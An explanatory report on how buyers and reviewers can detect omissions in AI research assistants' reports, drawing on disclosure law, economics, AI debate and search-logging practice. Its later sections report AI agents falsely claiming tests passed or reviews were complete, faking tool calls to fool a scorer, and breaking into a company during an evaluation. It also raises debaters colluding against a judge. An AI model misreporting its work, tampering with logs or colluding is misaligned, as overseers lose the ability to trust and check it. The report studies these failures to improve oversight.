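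Moab and the US government argued that investors know companies must report important trends, so they take silence to mean there are none. A buyer reads a due-diligence report with no mention of customers leaving in roughly the same way. The Court answered that accepting this argument would remove the words "statements made" from the rule and turn every failure to disclose a required fact into a half-truth.

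Other laws do penalize omissions. Section 11 of the Securities Act makes companies liable for leaving required facts out of a registration statement, the document they file before selling new shares to the public. The SEC can also act against a company for breaking Item 303 itself. In both cases, a rule states what the company had to disclose, so a court can check the document against the rule.

Moab's case continued after the ruling. In August 2024, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, dismissed the claim based on pure omission but revived the others (*Moab Partners, L.P. v. Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation*, 2024). According to the law firm A&O Shearman, Macquarie had made general statements about "changes in government regulations" and the cost of converting its tanks. Moab could argue that these statements were misleading without any mention of the sulfur rule.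 BLB&G, the investors' law firm, lists the defendants' latest requests to dismiss the case as pending after filings in March 2025 (*City of Riviera Beach General Employees Retirement System v Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation*). None of these rulings decided whether Macquarie had misled anyone.

The same silence about the sulfur rule could therefore be lawful or unlawful under Rule 10b-5(b), depending on what else the company said. Lower courts have struggled with this distinction. Katten, a law firm, describes a case in which investors complained that the money-transfer company MoneyGram had published performance figures without mentioning that it had failed to comply with regulations. The judge rejected the claim because the figures had no meaningful relation to compliance. In another case, the drug company Amgen had called a tax dispute "significant" without saying that the authorities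 wanted billions of dollars. The judge let that claim proceed because the vague description did not convey the size of the risk.

Omissions are hard to judge because a company leaves an unlimited number of things unsaid. A court needs either a statement that the omission makes misleading or a rule that required the company to disclose the information. Someone checking a research report has the same problem. If the law punishes only half-truths, a company may be safer saying nothing about an awkward subject, much as an AI assistant can protect its citation score by leaving out a difficult claim.

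### Which of these methods work for AI research assistants?

Reverse testing works wherever the checker can get a record that the assistant did not select or write. For the manufacturer, the buyer could use a year of bank receipts to rank the customers by how much they paid, then look in the report for the terms on which each of the ten largest can leave. The buyer would find no such terms for the customer that provides half the revenue, and would then know which documents to search.

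A checker could test a review of medical trials in a similar way. Researchers now register many trials before they have any results, so the checker can use a register to find trials that nobody published as well as those that the assistant missed. A register would help much less with old research, such as the hexamethonium papers of the 1950s. If an AI system reports on experiments that it ran itself, the checker could look in the report for each job from the computing centre's own log, and might find a failed safety test that the system did not mention.

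AI could make such tests more thorough. The PCAOB says it may make sense to test every item instead of a sample when, for example, auditors can automate the procedure. A program could trace every bank receipt to a customer and every customer to a contract, which would take a person weeks. A second assistant could then help read the contracts, as long as it got the records directly and not from the first assistant's notes.

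A bill missing from a ledger is an error because a ledger should contain every bill, but a report should leave out most documents, so a missing one is only something to investigate. Auditors can usually set a dollar threshold for which omissions matter, but no such threshold exists for a document such as a letter. Reverse testing also requires an independent record to start from, and sometimes none exists.

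The buyer can also adapt the request list. Instead of asking for a summary, the buyer could give the assistant fifty specific questions and require an answer to each, even if it is "none found". Many omissions would then become claims that a checker can test. For example, if the report states that no customer may cancel after a sale, the letter is evidence that the statement is false, and the checker can search for a counterexample on that one subject. But an assistant that had barely searched would also report "none found", so the checker would need to know how it had looked.

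Legal liability is harder to apply to AI-written reports. A warranty works partly because the seller knows the company and has money to lose. An AI research assistant has no money, and nobody can sue it. A law firm that signs the report can be liable for it. The assistant's supplier can also agree to be liable, but standard terms for AI products usually disclaim responsibility for accuracy. If nobody accepts liability, the buyer bears the whole loss from an omission.

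If the supplier gave a warranty, it would work differently from the seller's. The seller may know about the letter and be hiding it, so the threat of a claim can push the seller to disclose it. The supplier doesn't know the letter exists, so its warranty would be more like insurance, though it would give the supplier a reason to reduce omissions across all its customers' reports. If one report in 20 had an omission that cost the buyer $1 million, the supplier would have to charge an average of $50,000 a report to cover the claims. If the supplier refused to offer a warranty at any reasonable price, the buyer would learn something about how far the supplier trusted its own product.

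No one can claim for an omission until someone discovers it, either. The buyer of the manufacturer would find out when the customer left. But if a doctor reads an incomplete literature review, the doctor and the patient may never learn that a better treatment existed.

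## Can a critic or an opposing party be relied on to name what is missing?

If somebody points out the cancellation letter before the sale, the buyer can read its two pages in five minutes and renegotiate. That person must know about the letter and have a reason to mention it. The seller knows about it but would lose money by mentioning it. A rival bidder might want to scare the buyer off but may never have seen the letter. The buyer's own AI research assistant can open all 5,000 documents, but it may have missed this one or may gain nothing by reporting it.

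Economists have studied a simple version of this problem, in which the parties can't lie but can keep quiet.

### Why silence can give bad news away

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considers a salesman who can conceal any fact about his product but can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can test the product. The salesman still ends up disclosing everything that matters to the buyer.

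Suppose the manufacturer is worth between $0 and $100 million, with every value equally likely, and the seller has a document that proves the value. If all such sellers withheld the document, buyers would offer the average, $50 million. Any seller whose company was worth more than that would therefore disclose it. Buyers would then know that a silent seller's company was worth less than $50 million and would offer $25 million, so sellers with companies worth more than $25 million would disclose too. The offer to silent sellers keeps falling until only a seller with a worthless company has nothing to gain by disclosing.

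Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman, whose version also appeared in 1981. In this argument the buyer doesn't need a critic, because the buyer can simply assume the worst about anything the seller leaves unsaid.

As Milgrom himself points out, the argument assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the facts about the product. A buyer who could verify that statement would have little need of a critic.

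Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. This case is closer to a 40-claim report on 5,000 documents, where most omissions have an innocent explanation, so the reader can't treat each one as bad news.

The seller must also want to push the buyer's opinion in one known direction. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) drops that condition and finds that partial disclosure, or none, can also be a stable outcome. The argument is therefore harder to apply to an AI research assistant, which may have no stake in the price and may have left the letter out by accident. It fits the seller better, including one who uses an AI assistant to write the summary that buyers read first.

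### When the seller may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't harm the business. Later economists took up the explanation that managers may have no evidence and can't prove they have none. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes this as a common reason why unravelling fails. The buyer can't tell whether a silent seller is hiding bad news or has no news.

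Suppose now that the seller has the document with a probability of one half. A seller who has it discloses any value above some threshold x and hides anything lower. Silent sellers are then a mixture. Half of all sellers have no document, and their companies are worth 1/2 on average. Another x/2 of all sellers have a document and are hiding it, and theirs are worth x/2 on average. The buyer's best estimate of a silent seller's company is therefore

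(1/2 × 1/2 + x/2 × x/2) / (1/2 + x/2) = (1 + x²) / (2(1 + x))

A seller exactly at the threshold gains nothing either way, so this estimate must equal x. That gives

x² + 2x − 1 = 0, so x = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41

Sellers who have the document hide any value below 0.41. About 71% of sellers stay silent, and about 29% of those are hiding a low value. The buyer offers every silent seller 0.41. That overpays the sellers who are hiding bad news, whose average value is 0.21, and underpays those who don't have the document, whose average is 0.50.

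*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) generalizes this calculation. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the seller has the document with probability p, the threshold is √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Probability that the seller has the document | Values the seller hides |
|---|---|
| 50% | Below 0.41 |
| 90% | Below 0.24 |
| 99% | Below 0.09 |

The seller can hide less when the buyer is more certain that the document exists, so it helps to ask for things that every such company must have, such as the contract with its largest customer. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* similarly found, in a later model, that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has received any information.

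All of this assumes that the buyer draws the right conclusion from what is left unsaid. Real readers may not. In an experiment by Gehlbach and colleagues, people read mostly one side of an argument and still felt they had enough information.

### What an opponent adds

A buyer who isn't suspicious enough might rely on an opponent to point out what is missing. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts when nobody can lie. Competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is well informed about what to ask and what each party wants. If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, competition isn't generally enough. But it can partly or wholly make up for these weaknesses if the parties' interests are opposed strongly enough, or if the decision-maker is trying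 to serve the parties' welfare.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) says, in one form of the condition, that all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. The seller wants the buyer to know good news about the manufacturer. For bad news, the buyer needs someone who has it and gains when the buyer learns it.

An example with two drug companies shows how competition can fail. Each company's drug has a 20% chance of working well for any one consumer. Half the consumers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can either reveal how well its own drug works for each consumer or reveal nothing.

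| What the companies do | Company 1's share of consumers | Company 2's share of consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reveals | 25% | 25% |
| Only company 1 reveals | 20% | 40% |
| Both reveal | 34% | 34% |

Both drug companies would do better if both revealed how well their own drugs worked, but each does better by staying quiet whatever the other does. So competition leaves consumers with no information, whereas two colluding companies would have told them everything. If each company could also reveal how well its rival's drug worked, both would do so and consumers would learn everything.

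A critic who receives only the report and its 40 cited documents can't produce the letter either. The critic needs access to everything the assistant could have searched.

An opponent doesn't necessarily make the seller disclose more, either. Kartik and colleagues study parties who each have separate evidence. If disclosing and withholding evidence are both free, adding a second party doesn't change what the first one hides, even if the two want opposite things. The decision-maker gains only the second party's evidence.

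When hiding evidence is costly, however, legal duties to disclose and opposing parties reinforce each other. For example, US regulators fined Honda $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. A seller who is only just willing to pay such a cost knows that the truth is worse than the buyer will assume from silence. The seller therefore expects a second party's evidence to lower the buyer's estimate, which makes hiding less worthwhile.

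If disclosure is costly, the effect reverses. A seller who is barely willing to pay to disclose knows that the truth is better than what the buyer would infer from silence, and can hope that the other party's evidence will correct the buyer for free. Both parties then disclose less, and the decision-maker can end up worse off with two opposing parties than with one.

An AI research assistant can face something like a penalty for disclosing a disputed claim when the claim lowers its citation score. If a buyer hires two assistants and scores both this way, each might therefore disclose less than it would alone. But this would happen only if the assistants anticipated each other's reports, which they may not do.

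Another argument for using opponents is that they can have more reason to search hard. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite work by Dewatripont and Tirole on employers who can't observe how hard their investigators search and can pay them only according to the final decision. Two advocates with opposite aims then serve the employer better than one neutral investigator. The manufacturer's buyer could pay one team to argue for the purchase and another to argue against it. The second team would have a good reason to read the old delivery letters.

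### Debate as a search for omissions

AI researchers have a similar proposal called debate. In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, hoping that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute. In their early experiments, debaters revealed parts of an image to a judge who couldn't see all of it.

In a debate about omissions, one system could defend the statement "This report leaves out nothing that would change the decision", and the other could try to refute it with a single document. The defender can answer, which is an advantage over an ordinary critique. For example, if the customer has since signed a new contract without a right to cancel, the defender could point out that the letter no longer matters, which a critic working alone might not mention.

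The most relevant experiments hide a passage from the judge but show it to the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews several of these and reports that debate can beat consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer it has been assigned. The debaters help by quoting evidence that the judge lacks. Later experiments on mathematics, coding and logic found smaller advantages. These results suggest that an opponent can supply missing evidence, but the debaters already had the passage, whereas an opponent in due diligence would first have to find the missing evidence.

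Some debates let debaters bring in sources. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debaters were instructed to identify sources that could counter the opponent's claims and to give a web address for each. They were also warned that the judge might have limited access to evidence and would deduct points for unsupported claims. This format is close to what a search for omissions needs, but its aim is a correct verdict on a claim, which a judge can reach even if both sides leave out an important study.

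Other debates rule out new evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses detective stories, with each debater accusing a different suspect. Both have the same fixed pool of evidence and open with facts the researchers selected for them. In their rebuttals, they may reinterpret those facts but not add any. This is a sensible way to study persuasion, because the evidence stays the same while the arguments change. But a debater who notices during the rebuttals that a decisive clue is missing isn't allowed to mention it.

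None of these experiments began with a report that had a known omission and measured how often an opponent found it. Such a test would be fairly easy to run with planted omissions and a closed set of documents.

### Critiques of summaries

The best direct evidence comes from an older experiment in which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models at OpenAI to point out flaws in summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). One summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention that the setting was a video game, Minecraft.

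The team then asked people to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of passages a few pages long. Some worked alone, and others also saw eight critiques written by the model. Those who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws in about the same time. Most of the critiques were about missing coverage, and the number of coverage flaws people found also rose the most.

To check whether people found more flaws with help only because they accepted more bad suggestions, the team had some writers plant a hard-to-detect flaw and record what it was. People found 45% of these flaws with help and 27% without it. The writers judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so help didn't noticeably lower the quality of the critiques.

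These results are encouraging, especially from such an old model, but they fall some way short of what a buyer needs. The planted flaws weren't all omissions, people still missed more than half of them, and the whole source was a single short passage.

### Critics with the same blind spots

A critic that searches the same index with a similar model will tend to miss the same documents, as the overlap between the chatbots' searches for Cochrane's studies suggests. Two opponents can argue over the evidence they share without mentioning a document that neither has found.

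A critic can also share the writer's assumptions. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 5 took its main thesis, about the effect of a change in some diagrams, from a single source paper. In reviewing its own work, it identified the causal link as inferred rather than observed, but did not check whether the whole thesis merely repeated the source, even though it had listed other explanations, including funding and institutional authority. The work still received full marks. This one example was chosen to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

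A critic can still help when it uses the same model as the writer. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, the same model wrote some of the summaries and the critiques of them. People found a flaw in those summaries 78% of the time with the model's help and 54% of the time without it. A model can evidently identify gaps in its own work when it has the source. A shared index seems a more serious problem than a shared model, because criticism can't supply a document that neither side can open.

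Xiao and colleagues describe a statistical method that corrects for a search being more likely to open some documents than others. For documents the search had no chance of opening, the method can only put bounds on how far the conclusion might change.

The more practical remedy is to give the critic a different starting point. The critic could begin with the manufacturer's bank receipts, use another company's model and search tool, or, before reading the report, list the facts that would stop the purchase.

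### Too many small objections

A critic paid for each omission will have plenty to name, because the report on the manufacturer leaves out 4,960 documents. Even without such a reward, minor critiques increased the most in Saunders and colleagues' experiment, though people also found more major and critical ones. GPT-5.1 had a related problem in Chen and colleagues' tests, where it added words to most of the answer keys that were already complete.

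Gentzkow and Kamenica's results assume that nobody can obscure useful information by adding useless messages. That assumption is reasonable for an ideal reader with unlimited time, but not for a buyer with a week to decide. A seller's critic could hide the letter among 200 accurate complaints about minor matters such as parking permits.

One approach is to separate finding objections from judging them, as Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) did for mathematical solutions in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. One AI system proposes as many possible errors as it can, examining the solution as a whole and in smaller and smaller pieces. Another judges each proposed error separately as substantial, minor or not real. A person reviews only the solutions that pass this check.

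Judging a named error was much easier than judging a whole solution. On research-level problems, the same model scored 0.90 on the first task and 0.68 on the second, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a limit on how many valid solutions the system could wrongly reject, the method left people with 46% fewer invalid solutions to review, on average, than voting by several AI judges did. Further training of the second system raised the reduction to 57%.

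The same division of labour should work for omissions, but the scores may differ. An error in a proof is in the text being checked, whereas a judge assessing a missing letter has to know what the buyer needs and how the letter relates to other documents.

The buyer can also require the critic to support every objection with evidence that a third party can check: the document, the passage, and the conclusion in the report that the passage would change. "Page 2 of this letter lets the largest customer cancel, so the revenue forecast on page 6 is unsafe" would meet this requirement, but "The report neglects customer risk" would not.

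A fee for rejected objections would discourage trivial ones. Suppose the critic earns G for an accepted objection, pays L for a rejected one, and expects to be accepted with probability q. Objecting is worthwhile on average if

qG > (1 − q)L, or q > L / (G + L)

With a reward of $10,000 and a fee of $2,500, the critic should raise anything with a better than 20% chance of convincing the judge. If the fee were $40,000, that threshold would rise to 80%, and the critic would keep quiet about a letter with a 70% chance. A fee is another disclosure cost, so it should be small compared with the reward.

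The requirement for evidence also has a drawback, because a critic can't attach a document that nobody will release, such as an unpublished record of the illnesses in the 1978 hexamethonium study. The rules should therefore also allow checkable objections about the search, for example that PubMed didn't cover the 1950s.

### Who decides what matters?

A critic may produce the right document and still fail to change the verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines AI judges that are allowed to rule that the evidence on a claim is mixed but often pick a side anyway. In one test, the judges listed the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. In most of the cases where a judge wrongly picked a side, it had already listed the opposing evidence but gave it too little weight. The share was lower for two openly available models, at 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37.

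*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that people may be better judges of debates than weaker AI models are. However, the tasks were fairly simple and depended more on specialist knowledge than on long chains of reasoning. The researchers also chose which statements the debaters argued for, so the results don't show how people would cope with an AI system that could choose the most misleading claim available.

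For a purchase, the buyer could write down the price and the main reasons for it before the critic begins. The judge would then ask whether the new document changes the price or removes one of those reasons, which is a narrower question than whether the omission is important. The letter would clearly pass this test, since the price depends on the largest customer's revenue. The test still requires judgement, and a first-time buyer may not see why a document matters. But the critic has to explain the connection, which someone searching alone would have to work out.

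A critic who looks for omissions shouldn't be the only reviewer. Fox and colleagues found that a judge given eight worked examples, all about omissions, was worse at spotting added or altered material than any of the simple designs. They suggest that focusing on omissions may draw attention away from false statements.

### When the critic finds nothing

When a critic stays silent, the buyer is back in the position Dye describes and can't tell whether the critic searched thoroughly and found nothing or barely looked.

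Suppose that half of all reports have a material omission and that a critic names it 45% of the time, the rate at which people with AI help found planted flaws in summaries. Suppose also that the critic never objects to a complete report. If the critic says nothing, the probability of an omission is

0.55 / (0.55 + 1) ≈ 35%

If a report has a 50% chance of containing an omission, and a critic who catches 45% of omissions finds nothing, the chance that something is missing falls to about 35%. It would fall to about 9% if the critic caught 90%. If a second critic who also catches 45% found nothing, the chance would fall from 35% to about 23%, but only if the two miss things independently.

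A critic may also detect more problems than it reports. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models detected flawed summaries with how well they identified the flaws. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities narrowed as models grew larger, and concluded that the models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into critiques. An overseer can ask the critic for a separate estimate of how likely it is that something is missing. If the estimate is high but the critic names no omission, someone should look further.

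An overseer also can't assume that two AI debaters are opposed. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes that its form of debate relies on their being opposed, and that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. Human advisers can also have a reason to keep quiet. If the buyer's lawyers and bankers are all paid only when the sale goes through, none of them gains by raising the letter. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that when parties speak in turn, each may also stay silent for fear of prompting the others to reveal more. Having critics submit their objections separately and at the same time would remove that reason for silence.

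The buyer can test how far to trust a critic that reports no omissions by removing material from copies of earlier reports and mixing these copies with the real work. The share of planted omissions that the critic finds can replace the 45% figure if they are as hard to find as real ones. For example, finding 18 of 20 removed leases doesn't show that a critic would notice a missing two-page letter about delivery dates.

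## What records would let someone check how an AI assistant searched?

A record of the search would help a buyer decide how much to trust a critic who names no omissions, or a report that looks complete. People who write systematic reviews already publish such records so that readers can judge a search they did not see.

The most widely used checklist for reporting such reviews is PRISMA. Its 2009 version had three items on the search, which *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021) expanded to 16. PRISMA-S guides what reviewers report, not how they search. Cochrane kept its own rules for searching when it retired its separate reporting rules and endorsed PRISMA.

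### What systematic reviewers record

Before they start, reviewers publish a protocol with the question, the criteria for including studies and the planned methods. Cochrane says this lets other people criticise the plan and helps to avoid later decisions "influenced by the data". A reader can compare the protocol with the finished review to see whether the reviewers narrowed their criteria. The finished review alone might not show whether they had always meant to exclude small trials or dropped them only after those trials spoiled the result.

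Reviewers also name each database and, under the 2009 checklist, its dates of coverage, so readers can see where nobody looked. A line such as "PubMed, 1966 to 2001" in the Hopkins protocol would have made the missing years obvious. Under Cochrane's *Searching for studies*, reviewers should restrict a search by date only if they know that relevant studies could have appeared only in a particular period. They must also search specifically for harms when a review has separate criteria for evidence about them.

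Under PRISMA-S, a review should include every search string (the words and symbols entered into a database), "copied and pasted exactly as run". A checker can then spot a missing synonym, which a phrase like "we searched for studies of lung damage" would hide. AI-written strings need the same scrutiny. In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies*, Nasser, El-Hajj Fuleihan and colleagues (2026) had a language model write PubMed searches for 81 published reviews. They report an average recall of 10% for GPT-4o when it writes a string directly. Their four-step method, running on the smaller GPT-4o-mini, reached 87%. With that method, 62 strings found every study in the original review, but three found none.

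One failure occurred because the model relied on standard terms such as "adults", and an article used "workers" instead. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But the method started from the title and abstract of a finished review, which nobody has when starting a new search.

A librarian can catch some of these mistakes by reading the search strings before anyone relies on the results. PRISMA-S asks reviewers to describe any such peer review but doesn't require one. *Improving peer review of systematic reviews by involving librarians and information specialists*, the protocol for a randomised trial, has assessors mark four PRISMA-S items yes or no, because seeing whether a report contains them takes no judgement. This check doesn't cover the quality of a search string, which does take judgement to assess, so a string that finds nothing would still get a "yes".

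Screening mistakes need a different check. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* requires at least two people to decide independently whether each study qualifies, and to agree in advance how they will resolve disagreements. This exposes studies that one tired or biased reader rejected. In Webster and Kemp's medical example, one screener selected 94 papers that the other had rejected. Some of the 94 may not have qualified, but if the other screener had worked alone, nobody would have looked at them again.

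Lists of excluded studies let readers find misapplied rules. Under the 2009 checklist, reviews should give the number of studies excluded at each stage, with reasons, and Cochrane's reviews also name excluded studies. The names are more useful than the numbers because a reader can check whether a particular trial really had the wrong age group, but can't check a total such as "1,100 documents excluded as irrelevant". Lau and Golder needed Elicit's recorded verdict on each paper to discover that it had rejected an eligible study for scoring exactly 4.8.

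Cochrane requires reviewers to search trial registers for unpublished studies. It recommends searching the American register and the World Health Organization's portal separately, even though the portal includes the American register's records.

Reviewers often fall short of this. Rethlefsen and colleagues cite research in which only 64% of reviews co-authored by librarians had reproducible searches.

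AI tools now do some of the searching and screening. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement from Cochrane and three similar organisations, calls for human oversight and full reporting of any AI use that "makes or suggests judgements". Rejecting a paper from its abstract is a judgement, so reviewers would have to report using an assistant to do it. Cochrane adds that the people who write a review remain responsible for it. According to Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane selects Laser AI and Nested Knowledge for evidence synthesis platform study*, Cochrane issued guidance in March 2026 on AI at each stage of a review and is now studying two tools, without endorsing either.

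### What an AI assistant could hand over

An AI research assistant could supply nearly all of these records automatically, since it runs every search and opens every file on a computer. For the report on the manufacturer, the records might look like this.

| Record | A claim that someone can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sources searched, and sources it could not reach | It searched the main folders but could not open the archive | Whether there are other places that nobody listed |
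| Queries, with settings and dates | It searched for "termination" and "cancellation" | Whether other words would have found more |
| Results of each query | These 1,400 documents came up | Whether the search tool left out matching documents |
| Documents opened | It opened 300 of the 1,400 | Whether it understood them |
| Documents rejected, with reasons | It rejected a letter as routine delivery correspondence | Whether the rejections that nobody rereads were sound |
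| Stopping rule | It stopped after 50 results in a row added nothing | Whether the next result would have added something |

A checker can verify each claim in the middle column in a few minutes, but no one can check a claim as broad as "nothing is missing." The checker can rerun a query and compare the results, or read the rejected letter. If the assistant searched the web, the log needs to include saved copies of the results, because the same query may return different pages next month.

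Even before anyone checks individual entries, the log shows the buyer how many documents the report draws on. In this example, it draws on 300 of the 5,000 the seller supplied, or 6%, though the buyer may have assumed it drew on all of them. The assistant set aside another 1,100 after seeing a title or a few lines, and no query returned the remaining 3,600. If the customer's letter is among the 1,100, a checker who sorts the rejections by customer has a good chance of seeing it. If it is among the 3,600, the log can only show that those documents went unexamined, and somebody has to search or sample them.

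A list of the sources that the assistant could not access is probably the easiest of these records to produce and one of the most useful. The AUTOSYNTHESIS system left out one of seven studies because it couldn't download the full text. A reader who knew this could have asked a library for the paper.

The assistant should also record its question, criteria and stopping rule before its first query, as in a review protocol. Otherwise it could stop at any point and then describe a rule that fits. If the rule is recorded in advance, a checker can confirm from the log that the assistant followed it, though the rule may still be a bad one.

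If every entry passes, the checker has confirmed what the assistant did, but not that the search was complete, because the log can't show what other queries would have found. The recorded reasons also need some caution, because the assistant writes them itself.

### Why the assistant's own account is not enough

Two studies of AI agents suggest that asking the assistant how it searched, though simpler than checking the log, would be a poor substitute for it.

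Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied real sessions in which developers gave work to coding agents. At the end of a session, the agent writes a message about what it did. The software that runs the agent separately records each tool call, such as opening a file or running a command. Across 5,115 sessions, the final message omitted an average of 90.6% of the recorded actions.

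Much of this omission is ordinary shortening. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims. The measure matched each claim to at most one action, so even a perfectly honest message with four claims would leave out at least 55 of 59 actions, or 93%. Many actions, such as listing the contents of a folder, are also not worth reporting. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a high rate is weak evidence of bad work.

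More worryingly, some claims did not match the logs. In one message, an agent reported "All tests pass", but the log showed that it had only searched through the test files and had never run them. In another, an agent reported creating a request to merge code, but the log contained no such action. A person checked 99 claims that simple matching rules could not settle and found a supporting action in the logs for 36. The share is probably higher for claims in general. An AI judge accepted 66 of the same 99, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from the judge's overall figures. Anyone who uses an AI judge to compare reports with logs should expect it to be lenient.

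An agent's message matched its actions when it kept to its plan, but the further it departed from the plan, the more the message tended to resemble the plan instead. An assistant that planned to search four databases but searched only two might similarly report searching all four. The study compared only broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it doesn't show that these messages were false.

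Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, directly tested whether AI agents make false claims of completeness. They gave 12 models five tasks, each reviewing a large set of files, such as a company's software or a collection of mathematical proofs, and asked them to say how they had scoped the review. Every set was small enough for the models to read in full.

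The team used the logs to measure coverage, counting a file as opened if the agent had received at least one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In those runs, the agents claimed a complete review 52.8% of the time, didn't mention the gap 27.5% of the time, and disclosed it 19.6% of the time.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Runs in which the AI falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for runs in which it opened every file. Runs in which it admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but their readers knew the review was incomplete. These rates may not apply to easier work, because the researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

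A log can't reveal everything either. In a follow-up, the team gave a model a single file containing a defective proof and asked it to approve or reject the proof. In some runs, the model approved it and wrote that it had checked the proof line by line. It described the faulty step in its correct textbook form without mentioning the change, and wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. All the other steps did. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the version in the file.

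The log for such a run would correctly show that the agent opened the file. In the main experiment, agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the evidence had reached them, and missed about one in six. The buyer's assistant could similarly open the customer's letter, mistake it for an ordinary delivery schedule, and fail to report it, and someone would have to read the letter to catch the mistake.

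The assistant must also be unable to edit its log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in 2026. Some agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and tried out ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Having the data room's server record what the assistant opened is safer, because the assistant doesn't control that server.

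### Proving that a database withheld nothing

A log shows what a search tool returned, but the tool may have left out documents that matched the query. Computer scientists have a way to rule this out for some kinds of search.

Suppose the data room lists the manufacturer's contracts in order of their annual value, in millions of dollars:

2, 4, 6, 7, 8, 11, 15, 20

Before the buyer asks anything, the seller's computer turns each of the eight records into a hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if the record did. It combines the eight codes in pairs to make four, then two, then one. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the final code is its root. The seller gives the buyer the root, which commits the seller to the whole list in that order.

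The buyer now asks for every contract worth between 5 and 8. The answer is 6, 7 and 8, as it is for a query with the same range in *EVeCA* (2024). To show that the answer is complete, the server also returns the records on either side of the range, 4 and 11. *Integrity Authentication for SQL Query Evaluation on Outsourced Databases* (2018), a survey of these methods, calls these boundary records. The server adds two codes, one for the record 2 and one for the pair 15 and 20.

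The buyer's computer hashes the five records, combines the hashes with the two codes, and checks that the result matches the root it already holds. If so, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 11 are next to one another in the committed list. Since the list is in order, it contains no other contract between 5 and 8. To hide the 7, a server would have to present 6 and 8 as neighbours, which would produce a different root.

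*MHOT* (2026), a design for blockchains, uses a count instead. Its tree lets the checker verify how many records come before a given value. Here two records come before the value 5 and five come before the value 9, so the answer must contain 5 − 2 = 3 records.

Signing each record separately, as the owner did in an early scheme the survey describes, would not be enough to show completeness. A signature proves that a record is genuine, much as a citation check can show that a claim has a source, but it cannot show whether the server kept back other records.

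The proof also depends on what the seller committed to. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) explains that the records must be in order. If the seller had put the 7 after the 20, the server could truthfully present 6 and 8 as neighbours. If the seller had left out a contract altogether, every proof would still pass. *EVeCA* doesn't rely on the provider's root alone, and adds a separate challenge process to detect providers that hold incomplete data.

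More fundamentally, the proof covers only records that match a query, and these may not include every document that matters to the buyer. Similar proofs exist for keyword searches, so a server could prove that it had returned every document containing "termination". That proof would be valid even though the results omitted the customer's letter, which says "free to source elsewhere". Nobody can sort 5,000 documents by their importance to this buyer without first judging each of them.

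These proofs are still useful when an exact query, such as the largest customer's name, is a good place to start. If the letter contains that name and the seller indexed the letter, the server could no longer leave it out of the results. Ordinary web search engines don't provide such proofs.

### Inspecting the work or doing it again

Someone with a full log still has to choose between inspecting the assistant's work and redoing it independently. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers to compare the two directly. It describes a system of AI agents that writes test questions in finance, law and other fields from public documents. One agent builds a reference answer from quoted passages. Another gets the same passages and a description of what to work out, and produces its own answer without seeing the first. A third compares the two answers and traces every difference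 to its cause.

This repetition exposed a fault in the original in 5.9% of the finance cases and 16.2% of the law cases. To test whether inspection would have found these faults too, the team showed an AI inspector the uncorrected answers for 133 of them, along with the evidence for those answers. A second inspector then read the first one's report and checked the answers again. Together, the inspectors identified 76 of the faults (57%). For another 15 (11%), they questioned the right item but misdescribed the problem. They missed the remaining 42 (32%). For 29 of the missed faults, the repair had changed the main conclusion.

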